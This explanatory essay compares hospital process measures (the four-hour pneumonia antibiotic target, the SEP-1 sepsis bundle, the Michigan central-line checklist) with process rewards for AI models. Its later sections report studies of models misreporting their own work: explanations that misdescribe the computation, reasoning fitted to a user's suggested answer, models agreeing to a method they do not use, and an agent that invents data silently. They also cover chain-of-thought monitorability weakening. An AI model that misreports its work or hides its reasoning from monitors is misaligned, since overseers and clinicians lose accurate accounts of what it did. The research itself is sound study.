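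Payers have mostly measured process, even though patients care about outcomes. AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, gives two reasons. Hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so a fair comparison of death rates requires a difficult adjustment for how ill the patients were. Bad outcomes are also often too rare to compare reliably. If a hospital treats 100 pneumonia patients a year and each has a 12% chance of dying, the number of deaths will vary by chance between about 6 and 18 in most years. An improvement that saved one patient a year would not be noticeable amid this variation, but a rise from 60% to 90% in the share of patients treated on time would be.

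Hospitals can also use process measures to find what to fix. Donabedian, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, remarked that outcomes reflect everything that contributed to care, so finding what went wrong requires examining the process. Under his framework, according to AHRQ PSNet, the measured steps should have proven connections to outcomes, but payers did not always insist on that.

Some of the process measures seem to have worked well. *Accountability Measures* (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010) reports that the share of eligible heart-attack patients who left hospital with a beta-blocker, a drug that protects the heart, rose from 87.3% in 2002 to 98.3% in 2009. Nearly every US hospital took part, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

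Other measures rewarded paperwork. Good teaching and follow-up after discharge help people with heart failure, but reviewers scored hospitals on whether a clinician had ticked a box or otherwise documented the discharge instructions. A hospital could score well by designing a form with the right boxes. Researchers found no relationship between hospitals' scores on this measure and how many patients were readmitted.

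### Antibiotics within four hours

The best-known failure began with the reasonable idea that giving pneumonia patients antibiotics sooner should be better, since pneumonia can kill quickly and antibiotics treat the bacterial kind. *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined the records of 13,771 older patients who had not taken antibiotics before reaching hospital. Of those who got them within four hours of arrival, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. If the timing caused the difference, treating about 91 patients early would prevent one death.

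But doctors had not delayed treatment at random. A confused old man with no fever or cough may wait longer because nobody suspects pneumonia, and he may also be more likely to die. Houck and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness, but records rarely capture all of it. A 2008 review, *Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy*, found 13 observational studies with widely varying results. One weak study suggested that early treatment cut the odds of death by three-quarters. Another, which followed patients forward in time and adjusted for severity, found roughly double the odds of death with early treatment, but the estimate was very imprecise. The review concluded that the evidence did not confirm a benefit in stable patients.

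By then the target had been in force for years. Hospitals' public scores covered care from January 2004. According to the Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*, Medicare at first cut the annual payment increase by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that failed to report their data, and later by 2 points. These payments depended on reporting rather than on scores, but some insurers paid for high scores. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, wrote in *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008) that public reporting alone had led to huge changes in behaviour, despite almost no evidence that patients read the reports.

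Two before-and-after studies suggested that the target had made diagnosis worse. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared patients whom a hospital admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first halves of 2003 and 2005:

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
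| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Blood cultures taken before antibiotics | 46.7% | 69.6% |
| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Pneumonia still the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

By these percentages, the number of patients who turned out not to have pneumonia rose from about 48 to 131, which accounts for 83 of the 120 extra admissions. Death rates did not differ significantly. Blood cultures improved, so doctors had not become careless about everything.

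Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients, some from when the target for giving antibiotics was eight hours and the rest from when it was four. According to O'Reilly's (2008) news report on the study, 45.9% of patients met set criteria for pneumonia at admission under the eight-hour target, and 33.8% did under the four-hour target. The odds of meeting the criteria fell by 39%, while the share of patients who failed to meet them rose by about 22%, from 54.1% to 66.2%. The report is therefore wrong to say that doctors became 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia.

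The average wait for antibiotics in Welker's study barely fell, from 167 minutes under the eight-hour target to 158 minutes under the four-hour one. Doctors may have become more willing to diagnose pneumonia without working faster, or something else may have changed at the hospital between the two periods. Neither study had a comparison hospital without the target.

### Why early treatment was the safe choice

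The official score was the percentage of patients *discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia* who had received antibiotics within four hours. Consider a breathless woman who, after three and a half hours of tests, might have pneumonia or might have heart failure. Her doctor's decision affects the hospital's score as follows:

| | She has pneumonia | She has heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give antibiotics now | Raises the score | Does not count |
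| Wait for a firmer diagnosis | Lowers the score | Does not count |

Giving antibiotics never scores worse than waiting, even if the chance of pneumonia is only 5%. Unnecessary antibiotics might cause side effects, encourage resistant bacteria or distract doctors from her failing heart, but none of this would affect the score. O'Reilly also mentions a study linking antibiotic overuse under the target to an outbreak of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics make more likely.

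Wachter and his co-authors described the same incentive. Doctors had previously kept investigating until the diagnosis was clear, but the target gave them a strong reason to treat first. The target was based on studies of only patients with a known diagnosis, but it also covered people who had not yet been diagnosed.

High targets increased the pressure. HCPLive reports that a consortium of university hospitals aimed for 90% compliance. In one study of patients with pneumonia, described by HealthDay, 22% had arrived with signs unclear enough to justify a delay. A hospital that treated only the clear cases within four hours would reach 78%. To reach 90%, it would also have to treat more than half of the unclear cases that quickly, along with other patients who had the same unclear signs but did not have pneumonia.

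The harm looks smaller in national data. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009) analysed 13,042 emergency visits for respiratory symptoms. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia at 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% after, and gave antibiotics at 34% before and 35% after. Hospitals with better scores mainly had shorter waits for all patients, which is a real improvement.

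These results do not directly contradict the two hospital studies. Friedberg and colleagues could not tell whether diagnoses were right, and the number of diagnoses could stay the same if doctors made more wrong ones but also missed more real cases. They also could not identify which hospitals earned money for their scores. An earlier study of hospitals in a payment pilot had found more unnecessary antibiotics where timing scores were higher. Most likely, the target did harm in some places, perhaps where the pressure was strongest, without changing the national average much. Chassin's team, which included Wachter, wrote that the target "undoubtedly" led to inappropriate antibiotics. That is probably right for some hospitals, but nobody has established how many patients were affected.

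Regulators responded slowly. The National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures, replaced the four-hour target with a six-hour one in April 2007, partly because of "unintended consequences", according to a memo to Medicare's contractors (Poyer, 2008, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*). Medicare had to wait for its yearly rule-making, so it kept the four-hour target until the end of 2008. Hospitals could leave out cases of "diagnostic uncertainty", which removed much of the reason to treat too early. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit from its guideline and asked only that treatment start in the emergency department. Medicare's rules for 2012 removed the six-hour measure.

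### A sepsis protocol that stopped beating usual care

The four-hour target never had a randomised trial behind it. Early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for severe sepsis, did. In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues at a Detroit hospital reported on 263 patients whom they had assigned at random to the protocol or to standard care for their first six hours. Doctors following the protocol placed a catheter in a large vein near the heart and worked through a series of targets:

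1. Give fluid until the pressure in the vein reached 8 to 12 mmHg.
2. Give drugs to keep average blood pressure at 65 mmHg or above.
3. Check the oxygen in blood returning to the heart. If it was below 70%, transfuse red cells, then give a drug to strengthen the heartbeat.

Standard care had similar pressure targets but not the oxygen target. The protocol seemed to save about one patient in six, and guidelines soon adopted it. Three much larger trials then compared it with whatever doctors were already doing:

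| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 (one US hospital) | 263 | 30.5% in hospital | 46.5% |
| ProCESS, 2014 (31 US hospitals) | 1,341 | 21.0% in hospital by day 60 | 18.9% |
| ARISE, 2014 (51 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand) | 1,600 | 18.6% by day 90 | 18.8% |
| ProMISe, 2015 (56 English hospitals) | 1,260 | 29.5% by day 90 | 29.2% |

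ProCESS had a third group, whose doctors followed a simpler protocol that did not require the catheter. In that group 18.2% of patients died, a rate not significantly different from that in either of the other groups.

One explanation is that doctors had already adopted the useful parts of the protocol in usual care, so the protocol had little left to correct. By the 2010s they looked for sepsis sooner and treated it faster. Patients in the later trials had typically received about two litres of fluid before the trial treatment began, and most had already had antibiotics. Blood oxygen readings also fit this explanation. The average was 49% at the start of the Detroit trial, far below the target, but about 70% or higher at the start of the later trials.

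The Detroit result may also have been partly luck or peculiar to one hospital, whose patients were unusually ill. A pooled analysis of the three later trials gives this view some support. It found no benefit among the sickest patients, or in hospitals whose usual care tended to include less fluid and fewer blood-pressure drugs. A protocol should have helped most there if the only reason the later trials found no benefit was that usual care had already absorbed it. Still, even those hospitals were practising after a decade of sepsis campaigns. The trials do not show how much the original protocol contributed, but they show that by 2014 requiring all of it would have added cost and an invasive catheter without improving survival.

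### SEP-1 and the patients who fail it

Medicare nevertheless went on to measure sepsis care by its steps. Since 2015, hospitals have reported their compliance with SEP-1, a bundle of required steps. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) reports that a patient with severe sepsis must have a blood test for lactate, blood cultures and antibiotics within three hours. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must also get 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kilograms. Further steps are required within six hours, and patients in shock need the most steps.

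A case counts as compliant only if staff complete every step, so the compliance rate is lower than the rate at which they complete individual steps. If staff complete each step 90% of the time, a patient who needs three steps gets fully compliant care 73% of the time, and a patient who needs seven gets it 48% of the time. Sicker patients need more steps and are also more likely to die, so compliance would correlate with survival even if the steps had no effect.

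Rhee and colleagues tested how far such differences could explain the apparent benefit. They had clinicians read the full records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of those whose care complied, 11.9% died, compared with 16.1% of the rest. The table gives the odds of death with compliant care relative to noncompliant care, so a figure below 1 favours compliance:

| Patient differences taken into account | Relative odds of death |
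|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also the severity of illness | 0.86 |
| Also signs of a complicated case, such as confusion or a second acute illness | 1.08 |

The benefit disappeared, though the final estimate is compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in the odds to a near doubling. Among patients in septic shock, the relative odds stayed near 0.5 after the adjustments. The bundle might help these sickest patients, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Late antibiotics are probably the failure that matters most, but they caused only 16.5% of the failed cases in the study, while too little fluid caused 31%.

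A wider review, *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion from 17 studies, all observational. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, 12 of them compared patients whose care complied with SEP-1 to patients whose care did not. Five of the 12 found a benefit in at least one group of patients, and seven found none. Studies of national trends, summarised by Rhee and colleagues, found that hospitals used more broad-spectrum antibiotics, lactate tests and fluid after SEP-1 began, but that sepsis deaths did not fall as a result.

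Medicare decided in 2023 to make payment depend on SEP-1 scores, not just on reporting them. That October, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional bodies called on Medicare to retire the measure and judge hospitals on outcomes. Medicare has not done so. *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality* (Smith and Leibowitz, 2026) confirms that compliance still affected hospitals' payments in August 2026.

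Hospitals meanwhile try to raise their compliance scores. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community hospital that wanted to raise compliance from 57% to 69%. Standard computer orders and monthly education sheets did not achieve this, so the hospital required staff to fill in a paper "Sepsis Sheet". Such a form may remind a busy doctor to repeat a lactate test, or it may only improve the documentation.

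### The checklist in Michigan

Wachter's critique of the four-hour target had a co-author, Peter Pronovost, who had led the most celebrated success of process improvement in medicine. A central line is a tube that doctors pass into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. In 2006, Pronovost and colleagues reported on a project in Michigan's intensive care units that asked staff to do five things:

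- wash their hands
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic
- wear a mask, cap, gown and gloves, and cover the patient with a full sterile drape
- avoid the groin if possible
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs

Across 103 units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of line use within 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero.

The checklist was only one part of the project. Units also kept the supplies together on one cart, and nurses had authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Local teams led the work and regularly saw their own infection rates. Because every unit got the whole package and there was no control group, the study cannot show how much the checklist contributed or how much infections would have fallen anyway.

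In 2011, the sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, tried to explain the result. They did so in retrospect, using documents and the leaders' own accounts, so what they described was closer to a reported procedure than an observed one. They argued that units joined partly because their peers had, that staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve rather than an unavoidable consequence of intensive care, and that the infection figures made poor results hard to ignore. Leaders also applied pressure when necessary, for example by getting hospital executives to stock chlorhexidine.

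When England copied the programme, Dixon-Woods and another team carried out an ethnographic study in 19 units, observing and interviewing staff. Many staff thought they had already dealt with the problem, and some resented a scheme that a government agency had brought in from outside. The programme changed practice substantially in only a few units. Infections in English adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 days, but they were also falling in units that had not yet joined. The five steps therefore seem to have added less where staff had already adopted many of them, as with the sepsis protocol, and where staff felt less ownership of the effort.

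### Why the checklist did better

The central-line steps had stronger evidence behind them than the four-hour target or SEP-1. Trials had shown that chlorhexidine and full sterile barriers reduce infections, and there were clear reasons to expect the other steps to help. The four-hour target rested on a small difference in outcomes between patients treated sooner and later, who may also have differed in other ways. SEP-1 combines prompt antibiotics, which have good support in septic shock, with steps whose benefit is doubtful, and its all-or-nothing score gives them equal weight.

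The checklist also has few exceptions. Handwashing harms almost no patients, and the step most likely to have exceptions, avoiding the groin, includes the words "if possible". By contrast, a large volume of fluid can be dangerous for someone with a failing heart.

It probably mattered even more that staff always know when the checklist applies. Doctors know when they are inserting a central line. The antibiotic target and SEP-1 each apply to patients with a particular disease, and in the first few hours the hardest part of the job may be finding out whether the patient has it.

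Michigan's units could also fit the steps to their own routines, and they judged success by infections, so they could see when patients still got infected even though staff had followed the list. A hospital with a perfect antibiotic score got no such warning. Infection counts had their own problems, since the English researchers found that units collected and counted infections in different ways, though they saw little deliberate manipulation. The differences between Michigan's units and the hospitals scored on antibiotics all occurred together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

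### How far the comparison with a model goes

The four-hour score closely resembles GUIDER, the method for rewarding cancer pathways, but GUIDER counts a wrong answer as zero, while the hospital score left wrong answers out. If 30 of 100 breathless patients have pneumonia, a doctor who treats all 100 immediately scores 30 out of 30, because the other 70 are not counted. A score that covered all 100 patients and marked down unnecessary antibiotics would have shown that treating everyone was a poor policy. A developer who takes training cases only from patients with a confirmed diagnosis would make the same mistake, and training would not reward the model for waiting when it should.

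The problem of box-ticking also applies to process supervision of models, because a model can write the sentence a rubric requires as easily as a hospital can print a form.

But clinicians objected to the four-hour target. Doctors published the studies that discredited it, and the American Academy of Emergency Medicine (AAEM) rated the measurement of antibiotic timing in emergency departments "not acceptable". A model may write that a required step makes no sense for a particular patient, but the reward will not change unless someone reads the objection and acts on it.

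Clinicians also want their patients to recover, worry about being sued, and care what colleagues think. They may keep following their shared mindlines for years after a new rule is introduced. These influences could explain why the national figures for pneumonia changed so little. A model's existing habits can also persist under a new reward, but thousands of rewarded attempts can weaken them. A flaw in the reward that only a few hospitals exploited could therefore shape a model's behaviour much more completely.

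Developers have an advantage over Medicare because they can train two copies of a model, one with the step reward and one without, and compare them on the same cases before either advises a patient.

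## Language models that describe one method and use another

A language model can describe a procedure that it did not follow. Researchers found a small example in arithmetic when they compared a model's explanation of how it did a sum with its internal computation.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Inside the model, two calculations had run in parallel:

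- a rough one, in which something near 36 plus something near 60 makes a sum near 92
- an exact one for the last digit, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach. The real computation also worked out the last digit, but the researchers found a rough estimate where the model had described carrying.

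"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" explains that a model learns to describe methods by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through parameter changes that make its sums correct. Nothing in training makes the method it describes match the one it uses. Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations of their own behaviour had a similar origin.

To trace the computation, the researchers worked in three stages:

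1. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. It had 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. To see what a feature did in addition, they ran 10,000 sums, from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and plotted when it was active.
2. For a particular sum, they calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer, and kept the most important links.
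3. They changed features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as those links predicted.

The third stage matters because the first two describe only the stand-in. One test used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active as the model predicted the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

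Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". Their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, they chose to publish successes, and the stand-in model misses some of what the original does. The addition study therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often this happens. Goodfire's later *A Geometric Calculator* supports the account of parallel calculation. It describes a language model that also adds by solving several smaller problems at once.

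The model also gave its account after it had answered, and it couldn't write out its working first because it was asked for one word. Reasoning written before an answer could be more reliable, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

### Working written before the answer

To see whether such reasoning is faithful to the computation behind the answer, Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its working first:

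| Calculation | What the model wrote | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation using the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | Apparently a guess (it had no calculator) |
| The same cosine, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | A cosine of 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5 | The model divided 4 by 5 to choose 0.8 |

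In the last case the model did use its written working, since it went on to multiply 0.8 by 5. The working was still misleading, because the model presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation when it had chosen that number to reach the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning about the cosine changed to match, but the square root stayed the same.

Other researchers run similar tests without looking inside the model. They ask a question with and without a hint, and if the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint took real calculation, the models had to write that calculation out. A single disclosure rate for a model would be misleading, because the rate depends heavily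 on how much work the hint requires.

Simple medical questions may not require written working either. Lindsey and colleagues described to a model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. Features for pre-eclampsia were active inside the model although the word had not yet appeared. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

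The model's hidden steps therefore resembled a doctor's in that case. In another, it recommended asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain, and wrote a long explanation of how the answer would change the diagnosis. The researchers could not tell from the traced computation whether the model had really compared the possible diagnoses. They warn that relying on written reasoning may not be acceptable in medicine.

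### Promised and performed steps

When a procedure consists of actions, researchers can compare a model's words with a record of what it did. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 50 files, with tools for reading them one at a time or in a batch. Software logged every use of a tool. Shin defines the gap as follows:

compliance gap = rate at which the model agrees to the method − rate at which it uses the method

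Each model had ten sessions under each of four wordings. These are the rates at which the models actually followed the required method:

| Model | Default | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
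| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Under the default wording, which Shin gives as "check these files", Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten sessions and used it in none. If the models received no other instruction about method, reading the files in a batch was reasonable, but agreeing to do otherwise was still misleading.

The other columns show that the models' compliance can rise above zero when conditions change. Oddly, mentioning a deadline produced higher average compliance (75%) than banning batch reading did (about 66%). In further experiments, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

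Compliance also varied by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but followed an instruction to find and mask personal information before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so a tempting shortcut tool can't explain the failure. Shin suggests that training rewards text that people like, and that people like to see reasons but cannot see the order in which a model did things. The results fit this explanation, but none of the main experiments varied the training reward to test it.

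Shin also argues mathematically that a gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. The proof shows only that two models can earn the same reward while one does more of the promised work. Such a reward doesn't favour the more honest model, but the gap is a risk and not inevitable, because a model that did all the work it promised could still earn the maximum.

Nine non-experts tried to judge from the text alone whether the models had complied. As a group, they correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Language models given the same three-way choice averaged 40% to 53%, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the text contained some evidence. A program that read the logs was at least 95% accurate.

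Supervisors in the aircraft hangars had only a signature as evidence, but developers can read an agent's log. A reward for opening each file should therefore depend on whether the log shows the file was opened. FaithMed's training did something similar when it scored the model's searches. No log records a step like "considered other diagnoses", so a scorer can rely only on the model's own report.

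### More right answers, more false steps

Written reasoning can also get worse while answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's explanations of medical exam questions. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, checked each step for factual errors, and two clinical experts independently checked a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

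| Share of steps with a factual error | Before training | After training | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| According to the first expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| According to the second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

Meanwhile, accuracy, measured by the most common of 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Voting helps explain how both could happen. In 123 of the 159 questions that training turned from wrong to right, the right answer had already been the runner-up, so a modest shift in the votes was enough to change the winner. Accuracy also depends only on the final letter, not on the many medical claims in the explanation.

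On one question, the model chose the right option both before and after training. Before training, it reasoned correctly about a rejected option, but after training it confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Across the questions it answered correctly both times, the share of steps with an error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The trained model used cautious words about as often as before, so readers could not tell from its tone that it was making more errors.

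About 4% of the training explanations came from showing the stronger model the right answer and asking for reasoning that led to it. On a subset of the questions, leaving these out cut the increase in errors by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points. Explanations written to justify a known answer seem to make especially poor training material, which is a concern for any developer who asks experts to write up decisions they have already made.

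This study measured whether steps were true, not whether they were faithful. A model can state a false fact and still rely on it to reach its answer. The trained model was less committed to an answer before it began writing than the untrained one, which counts against the idea that it chose an answer first and made up reasons afterwards.

The researchers also studied imitation rather than rewards for steps. Errors increased less in larger models. They did not increase on a set of science questions with short explanations, and a weaker model, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after training.

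### What a reward on written steps changes

Process supervision based on text rewards a model's words directly and its computation only indirectly. Rewarding better written steps can improve the computation if the model uses those steps to reach its answer, but may improve only the description if it doesn't. A maths teacher would give full marks to Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1, and training on those marks would reinforce the explanation without making the model add that way.

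*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training pressure on visible reasoning can make it less informative about how a model decides. The paper also says process supervision might teach safer reasoning and help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. OpenAI promoted process supervision in 2023, partly for safety reasons, but now tries to avoid grading written reasoning during reinforcement learning. When it discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, it found no clear loss of useful information in that reasoning, though it still expects that enough pressure would cause one.

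The risk that a model will describe one procedure and use another probably depends on how well the rewarded procedure works. The experiments in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* suggest that written reasoning stays useful when the text that earns a reward also helps the model produce a good output. A documented procedure meets this condition if it works well, but not if an undocumented one works better, because a model can then earn the most reward by using the better procedure and describing the approved one.

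### Problems too long to solve silently

A model is less likely to describe one method and use another when a problem is long. It does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so if a problem has many steps that depend on one another, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. Similarly, people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,729 by 386. Dhoot's finding about complicated hints fits this account.

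"Monitorability" is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to cause harm, from its reasoning or actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which compared models, found that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that monitors do better when they see the reasoning than when they see only the actions. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed when asked to, which suggested that they would struggle to hide things in it.

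The protection has since weakened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were better at silent reasoning, and some design changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

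The first of these trends is awkward because better text prediction is a basic goal of model development. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better are also better at silent reasoning, and argues that all leading developers should publish how the two abilities are related in their own models.

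According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning and at controlling the reasoning it does write. OpenAI attributes this to greater capability, not to the model's design or direct pressure on its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

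Suppose one model can work through four dependent steps silently and its successor can manage ten. The first would have to write something down to follow a six-step clinical pathway, but the second could write out the approved pathway without relying on it. Many textbook procedures are short, and the pathway for the lung cancer patient had only two written steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, recognised pre-eclampsia without writing anything first.

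Some training can make reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that this can happen early in training on right answers alone, but depends strongly on the training data, including its variety. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. The reward doesn't require a list of approved steps, and it improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also helped in models without that problem.

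Such a reward doesn't require the model to follow an expert's procedure, but the model's stated reasoning can predict its answer without explaining how it reached that answer. For example, an explanation that includes "carry the 1" can correctly predict a sum of 95 even if the model added the numbers another way.

### Who the harm falls on

A misleading explanation harms the people who rely on it, even if the model's answers are no less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 85 of 100 cases, and a doctor reads its reasoning before acting. If the reasoning shows how the model decided, the doctor might correct 10 of the 15 errors and leave the right answers alone, so 95 patients get the right treatment. If the model always describes the textbook procedure instead, the doctor might catch only three errors, and 88 patients get the right treatment. A test of the model's answers would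 give 85% either way, but a trial that measured the doctor's final decisions would show the difference.

In auditing, harm can occur even when every answer is correct. If a client pays for someone to open all 50 files and the model summarises them in one batch, the summary may be accurate, but the auditor who signs the report has certified work that nobody did.

By contrast, the models that imitated cancer pathways gave more wrong answers, which would harm patients whether or not anyone read the reasoning. A false explanation does little harm to someone who uses only the model's answer and can check it independently. But a medical student who studies the explanation may learn its false claims. So may the next model, since developers often train new models on older models' reasoning and keep any example that ends in the right answer. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that many of the examples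 kept this way would contain false steps.

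## Recorded human work as a source of process rewards

If manuals and experts' accounts misdescribe a job, a developer could record people doing it and reward a model for taking the same steps. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made such recordings for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which compares people with AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software). They did not use the recordings to reward a model, but their results suggest what such a reward would have favoured.

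### Sixteen tasks at a computer

The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, such as matching invoices or designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI tools. The researchers gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

A recording tool saved each person's mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. An average session had 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. They turned each session into a workflow in three stages:

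1. A program split the session wherever the screen changed sharply, for example from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose.
3. The model described the goal of each piece, then grouped the pieces into larger steps and described those.

The agents' sessions went through the same stages. To compare two workflows, the researchers had a language model pair up the steps, then corrected the pairs by hand.

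People and agents took similar large steps. According to the paper's main text, 83.0% of these steps matched (74.6% according to its appendix), compared with 83.5% between two people. The smaller steps were very different. Agents wrote programs for nearly every task, even for making slides and logos, while people mostly worked through the screens of software such as Excel and PowerPoint. Agents matched 34.9% of the smaller steps when the person had also written programs, and 7.1% when the person had not.

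| Kind of task | Large steps that matched | People's score | Agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Programs scored each task by checking several points in it, and the scores averaged 84.6% for people and 47.3% for agents. The agents' steps matched people's most closely in engineering, where the agents scored lowest. Each row covers only two to four tasks, so this doesn't show that matching people lowers quality. But an agent can attempt the same steps as a person and still fail, for example because it can't get a server to start.

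On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, the only agent whose costs the researchers measured, cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the model. Dividing these costs by the scores gives roughly $29 for people and $3 to $5 for OpenHands, but this leaves out the cost of finding the agents' mistakes.

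### What a reward for matching people would have penalised

A reward for matching people's smaller steps would have penalised the agents for writing programs, even where a program worked better. Wang and colleagues point out that cleaning a 10,000-row spreadsheet with a program is faster and less error-prone than editing it by hand. A large enough bonus for matching people, like one for following a document, would teach an agent to click through Excel even if it made more mistakes that way.

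A reward for matching only the large steps would have left the agents free to write programs, but it could also have rewarded faked work. One agent that had to copy amounts from images of bills into a spreadsheet could not read the images, so it made up plausible amounts and did not say so. Wang and colleagues found that workflows extracted from such sessions often just restate the instruction, as in "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". A step like that would match the human workflow.

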